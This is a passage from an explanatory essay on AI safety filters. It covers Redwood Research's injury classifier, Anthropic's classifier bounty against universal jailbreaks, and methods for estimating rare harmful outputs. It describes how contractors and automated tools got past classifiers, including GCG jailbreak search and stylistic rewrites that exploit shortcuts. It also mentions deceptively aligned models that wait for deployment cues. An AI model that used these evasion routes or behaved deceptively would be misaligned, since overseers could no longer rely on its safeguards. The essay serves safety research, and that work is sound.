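Refusals matter more for a chatbot than they did for Redwood, whose generator could write another sentence when one was rejected, because someone whose legitimate chemistry question is refused gets no answer. For a second 2025 version, Sharma's team therefore capped the rate of false alarms and then chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within that limit. That version raised refusals on Claude's traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. It blocked over 95% of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14% for Claude without the filters, but it was not tested in the same contest with human attackers.

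Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype, and about 183 took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly every question in a domain. None of the 113 reported attacks got answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives, but nine did so on more than six questions. The prototype therefore failed by Redwood's standard, which allows no failures.

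Sharma and colleagues chose a weaker standard because they were worried about a novice who needs help with a long process. Their best attacker got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each step of a process, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting one for all $N$ steps is $0.6^N$, or about 0.6% for ten steps. The team calls this probability model illustrative, and real steps are unlikely to be independent or equally hard. The argument wouldn't have helped Redwood, because the harm it was trying to prevent took only a single injurious sentence.

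These experiments give the clearest support for Redwood's expectation about model size. Sharma's team trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data, and the larger ones caught more attacks at the same rate of false alarms. Training on more data and on more kinds of disguise also helped.

Further testing found weaknesses in the first design, including attacks that a classifier could recognise only by reading the question and the answer together. Cunningham and colleagues therefore let one classifier read both. To save computation, they first screened traffic with a linear probe, a simple detector that uses the chatbot's activations. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic on to the full classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so together they caught more attacks than either did alone. The result suggests that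 developers can benefit from monitoring both a model's text and its internal states.

In human testing, attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in the earlier design over 695,000 attempts (0.019 per thousand) and one in the final system over 198,000 attempts (0.005 per thousand). Because the final system's rate is based on a single weakness, its usual 95% interval runs up to 0.028 per thousand, so these numbers alone don't establish that the final system is harder to break. No attack on the final system got answers to all eight test questions at half the detail of an unprotected model. An intermediate version had passed the same test in the bounty programme, but experts outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

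## The gap between resisting attacks and being reliable on ordinary text

Adversarial training made Redwood's classifier about twice as hard to attack, but the classifier missed two or three injuries in ordinary stories with or without the training. That test was too small to show much about whether the training helped or hurt on ordinary text. Someone who prefers training on internal states could still cite it as weak evidence that training on written attacks doesn't fix everyday failures, and someone who prefers stronger attacks could reply that the training at least did no visible damage.

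Ziegler told Filan that the time needed to find an attack and the error rate on ordinary text loosely match two ways a deceptively aligned model might fail. Such a model behaves well in training while pursuing some other goal. It might wait for a clear sign that it has been deployed, which is the kind of change an attacker imitates. Or it might fail at random, so rarely that the failure probably never appears in training but eventually would in deployment.

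### The test on ordinary stories

The team took 100,033 prompts at random from its fan-fiction archive and had the generator continue each one. It had chosen the original training snippets to contain more injuries, using rules such as looking for "sliced" near a sword but not near bread, but it applied no such rules here. Two people labelled every snippet, and a third settled their 391 disagreements. The labellers found injuries in 2,447 snippets, or 2.4%.

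| Classifier's training data | Injuries missed, out of 2,447 | Harmless snippets rejected | Estimated failures of the whole system, per 100,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary snippets only | 2 | 25.5% | 3.0 |
| With unaided attacks added | 3 | 27.0% | 4.9 |
| With paraphrases added | 2 | 27.8% | 3.4 |
| With tool-assisted rewrites added | 2 | 24.5% | 2.2 |

The low miss rate came from the conservative threshold. The first classifier had seen no written attacks and already missed only two injuries, because it rejected anything that scored above about 0.17%. The price was a quarter of all harmless text. (All four classifiers did train on slightly perturbed inputs, a standard technique, so the table isolates the effect of the written attacks.)

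When Redwood Research announced the results in May 2022, it estimated that filtering had cut the share of outputs containing injuries from about 2.5% to 0.003% before any adversarial training. Some readers confused this roughly thousandfold gain with the doubling in attack time, and dmz explained in the comments that the two had different causes.

The last column of the table needs a correction, because the system keeps drawing sentences until the classifier accepts one. A prompt that mostly leads to injuries takes many draws, and each draw is another chance for the classifier to make a mistake. Ziegler and colleagues therefore generated 100 fresh continuations for each prompt $x$ and measured the share $a(x)$ that the classifier accepted. The estimated failure rate is

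$$\hat F=\frac{\sum c(x,y)/a(x)}{\sum 1/a(x)}$$

where the sums run over the snippets that the classifier accepted, and $c(x,y)$ is 1 if people labelled the continuation $y$ injurious and 0 if they did not. If the classifier accepts one continuation in 20, the prompt counts 20 times.

The May announcement gave the failure rate as 0.003% before adversarial training and 0.002% after it, with large error bars. Both classifiers missed two snippets, so the apparent fall comes from the weights of those snippets. Weights ranged up to 100, and a single miss with that weight would have raised the first classifier's estimate from 3 to roughly 100 failures per 100,000. Ziegler and colleagues warn that, for this reason, their confidence intervals are probably too narrow.

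The "ordinary" text was also fairly narrow. The team had accidentally trained the generator on only the first part of an alphabetical archive, which had many stories about Alex Rider, a teenage spy. Ziegler agreed with Filan that the test may therefore cover a narrow range of injuries.

### "Did not hurt" and "did not help"

Ziegler and colleagues report in the published paper that adversarial training "did not hurt" performance on ordinary text. The September retrospective lists the same result among the project's failures, because the training had not reduced the random failure rate. The May announcement had included both points. Ziegler told Filan in August that the training "didn't improve reliability on the normal distribution at all".

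Adversarial training did no visible harm to the classifier's performance on ordinary text. This was worth reporting because by the last round the team had replaced 18,910 ordinary training snippets, about 11% of the total, with attacks and paraphrases, which could easily have made the classifier worse at its original job.

But two misses in 2,447 is a rate of 0.08%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01% to 0.3%. The first and last classifiers have the same count and so the same interval, which spans a factor of about thirty. Suppose the true miss rate was $p_1=0.082\%$ before training and half that, $p_2=0.041\%$, afterwards. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, with a separate test set for each classifier, one needs about

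$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}\approx 58{,}000$$

injurious snippets per classifier. At 2.4% injurious, that means labelling some 2.4 million random snippets for each. The team had about 4% of that.

Ziegler's team ran every classifier on the same snippets, which is more efficient. In the best case for that design, where training fixes half of the old misses and adds no new ones, the test would need about 19,000 injurious snippets, or nearly 800,000 random ones. Redwood put the cost of labelling 30,000 examples at about $10,000, so labelling the random snippets would have cost around $260,000.

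The test on ordinary text could not have shown a statistically significant improvement. Even if the final classifier had caught every injury, the difference between two misses and none would have been well within chance (two-sided p = 0.5). The test could have shown serious harm, since ten misses against two would have been significant. The counts therefore give some support to the claim that the training "did not hurt", at least if that means the miss rate did not rise fivefold or more, but they provide almost no evidence about whether it helped.

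Higher thresholds provide better evidence because classifiers miss more there, which makes differences easier to detect. A reader of the announcement suggested that future projects choose tasks where misses and false alarms both matter, so that a very low threshold can't hide the misses. dmz agreed that this might have been wise, but pointed out that the classifiers hardly differed at higher thresholds either. The paper plots their performance at 20 thresholds from 0.01% to 10%. Wherever the first classifier misses at least 2% of injuries, 2,447 examples are enough to detect a halving of that rate. The curves are therefore evidence against a large improvement at those thresholds, but they don't show whether there was one at the threshold Redwood used.

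The missed snippets themselves are few enough to read. There were four in all:

- All four classifiers missed a remark about somebody's "past life", which technically implies a death.
- Every classifier except the final one missed "Not like Alex", said just after a character reflects that he won't die forgotten. This is the only miss that the researchers judged clearly injurious.
- Only the final classifier missed a character telling Logan, "You didn't look so good last time I saw you." Logan may have been hurt, or he may have been drunk.
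- Only the classifier trained on unaided attacks missed a suggestion that someone stay for a couple of nights, after talk of a cut that needs stitches.

The final classifier fixed one of the first classifier's misses and added a new one. Because of a misunderstanding with the labelling company, the test labels had no "Unsure" option, so people had to choose one of the two labels for borderline cases. At a failure rate this low, a couple of debatable labels can decide the result.

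### Did the classifier learn to spot attacks?

The retrospective suggests that much of the gain in robustness came from the classifier learning to spot telltale signs of the contractors' attacks and flag similar text, without getting better at recognising injuries elsewhere. That would explain why it became harder to attack but no more reliable on ordinary stories. The lack of improvement on ordinary stories is not well established, though, because the test could not have detected an improvement.

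Such a shortcut would certainly have worked on the training data. Contractors who swapped in words from a menu often produced strange prose, such as a hospital scene "with the thick cords appended between him and the care mechanisms". In the training data, 62% of the tool-assisted rewrites were injurious by the paper's count, or 79% by the retrospective's, compared with 10% of the original snippets. Odd phrasing was therefore good evidence of an injury, whatever the sentence meant. Ziegler also told Filan that contractors relied on "a handful of different strategies", which would have made their work easier to recognise.

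The classifier's scores also fit this account. In the follow-up analysis, nearly all the held-back rewrites scored below 50%, but Ziegler and colleagues report in the paper's appendix that the classifier let through very few of those that described injuries. It seems to have responded to vague signs of injury rather than understood the text. On ordinary text, though, the final classifier rejected slightly fewer harmless snippets than the first.

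Two of the classifiers had not trained on any tool-assisted rewrites. One had trained on unaided attacks, and the other on both unaided attacks and paraphrases. Contractors using the tool still took longer to beat each of them than the classifier before it. Traces left by the tool can't explain that increase, but it might come from habits that contractors had with or without the tool, such as hinting at an injury instead of describing it.

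A classifier that had learned to catch hints should eventually miss less in ordinary text, because all four misses there were hints. One miss fixed and one added is too little evidence to tell whether this happened.

The existing data would allow a more direct test of whether the final classifier has learned to recognize injuries or reacts mainly to style. About 250 of the 1,584 tool-assisted rewrites in the test set turned out to be harmless, and a classifier that reacts mainly to style should reject these almost as often as the injurious ones. The comparison would have to use rewrites aimed at the earlier classifiers, because those aimed at the final one could only be submitted if they got past it. Ziegler and colleagues report how often injurious rewrites got through, but not how often the classifiers rejected harmless ones. They released the attacks and the classifiers, so someone else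 could check.

For now, telltale signs probably explain part of the gain. FAR AI later found that robustness depended on where in a text the attack appeared. This shows that classifiers do take such shortcuts, though FAR AI's attacks were much simpler.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Ziegler and colleagues knew that random sampling was a poor way to compare classifiers that almost never fail. They suggested trying something like adaptive multilevel splitting, a method for estimating the probability of rare events. Stefan Webb and colleagues had applied it to image networks. Ziegler later wrote that he was most excited about techniques that could find errors "even when they're extremely rare".

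Wu and Hilton (2024) worked on this problem at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies alignment theory, in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used small language models with one, two or four layers and asked how often a random input would make the model predict a particular token. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and found the true values by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs, too few for random sampling to be useful.

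One approach was importance sampling. Instead of drawing inputs from the original distribution $p$, the method draws them from another distribution $q$ in which the rare output is more common, and then corrects for the change:

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[\text{rare output}]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{rare output}]\right]$$

An input that is a thousand times as likely under $q$ as under $p$ counts for a thousandth as much. Wu and Hilton built two versions that both use the model's gradients to find promising inputs. One adapts GCG, the automatic jailbreak search.

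The other approach, activation extrapolation, estimates how likely a rare output is without having to find an input that produces it. The better of its two versions records the model's final activations on ordinary inputs and splits each set into two parts. It then combines the first part from one input with the second part from another, and counts how often the combination would produce the target token. This turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, but the estimate is right only if the two parts vary independently.

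Both approaches beat random sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate. Wu and Hilton were still more interested in activation extrapolation because of how it might be used in training. A developer who can estimate the probability of a bad output can also adjust the model to lower that estimate. With importance sampling, this means finding inputs that cause the bad output and training on them, which is essentially adversarial training. Activation extrapolation could lower the estimate without any such inputs, so training against an estimate is more general than adversarial training. The risk is that the model learns to violate the estimator's assumptions, which would lower the estimate without changing the real probability.

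Their example of where this would matter is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, which is a scrambled code. Nobody knows how to find an input that gives a chosen code, but the probability of getting that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. Redwood's announcement had made a similar point with a model that fails when it sees a valid Bitcoin record long enough to imply that the year is 2030. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, used a model that misbehaves once it detects that the year is 2032, and argued that methods that examine a model's internals are more promising here than those that don't.

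These methods could not yet have measured how often Redwood's filter failed. Wu and Hilton use inputs made of independently chosen tokens, and their rare event is a single output token, which a program can check. Redwood would have needed the probability that a story sentence contains an injury and the classifier accepts it, and only people could reliably judge whether a sentence contained an injury. Wu and Hilton suggest using another model to define complicated failures, for instance by asking GPT-4 whether some code has bugs. For injuries, this would require a reliable automatic judge, which Redwood's automated red-teaming had also lacked.

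Wu and Hilton do not cite the 2022 study, but some of the same people were involved in both projects. Paul Christiano originally proposed the Redwood project, according to its acknowledgements, and played "a significant role" in advising Wu and Hilton's. Hilton had also read a draft of the 2022 paper, and Jean-Stanislas Denain commented on drafts of both. The overlap shows that the two groups shared advisers and concerns, but not that the injury results prompted the later work. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* makes the theoretical case for estimates like Wu and Hilton's, based partly on the shortcomings of adversarial training.

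In July 2026 adaptive multilevel splitting itself reached language models. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, break one very unlikely event into a series of likelier steps:

$$\Pr[s\ge\tau]=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\Pr[s\ge L_k\mid s\ge L_{k-1}]$$

Here $s$ is a score for how close the model is to producing the target token, and the levels $L_k$ rise in stages to $\tau$, the score at which the model produces it. The method starts with many samples, discards those below the first level, copies the survivors, changes the copies at random without letting them fall below that level, and repeats the process for the next level. An event with a probability of one in 100 million can then be split into eight steps, each with a probability of one in ten. Text is hard to alter in small steps, so Parulekar and Liu apply the method to the model's activations.

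A later test on Wu and Hilton's benchmark ranked the methods differently. Importance sampling often found no examples of the rarest outputs and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Without that adjustment, and with a score that penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting was the most accurate method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with activation extrapolation on the two-layer model. When the score penalised underestimates much more heavily, activation extrapolation did better because it tends to overestimate, a bias that a developer worried about catastrophes might reasonably prefer.

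The new method may count activations that no actual input could produce, a problem that real text does not have. Nobody has tried it on a model of modern size, and Parulekar and Liu describe it as a diagnostic that cannot certify a model as safe. They also mention work by Rico Angell and colleagues (2026) that is closer to Redwood's situation. Angell and colleagues estimate how often a model will give a harmful answer to a fixed question by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweighting the results.

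Parulekar and Liu cite Webb's work on image networks and Wu and Hilton's benchmark, but not the 2022 study. They seem to have arrived at the technique independently of Redwood, which had recommended it four years earlier.
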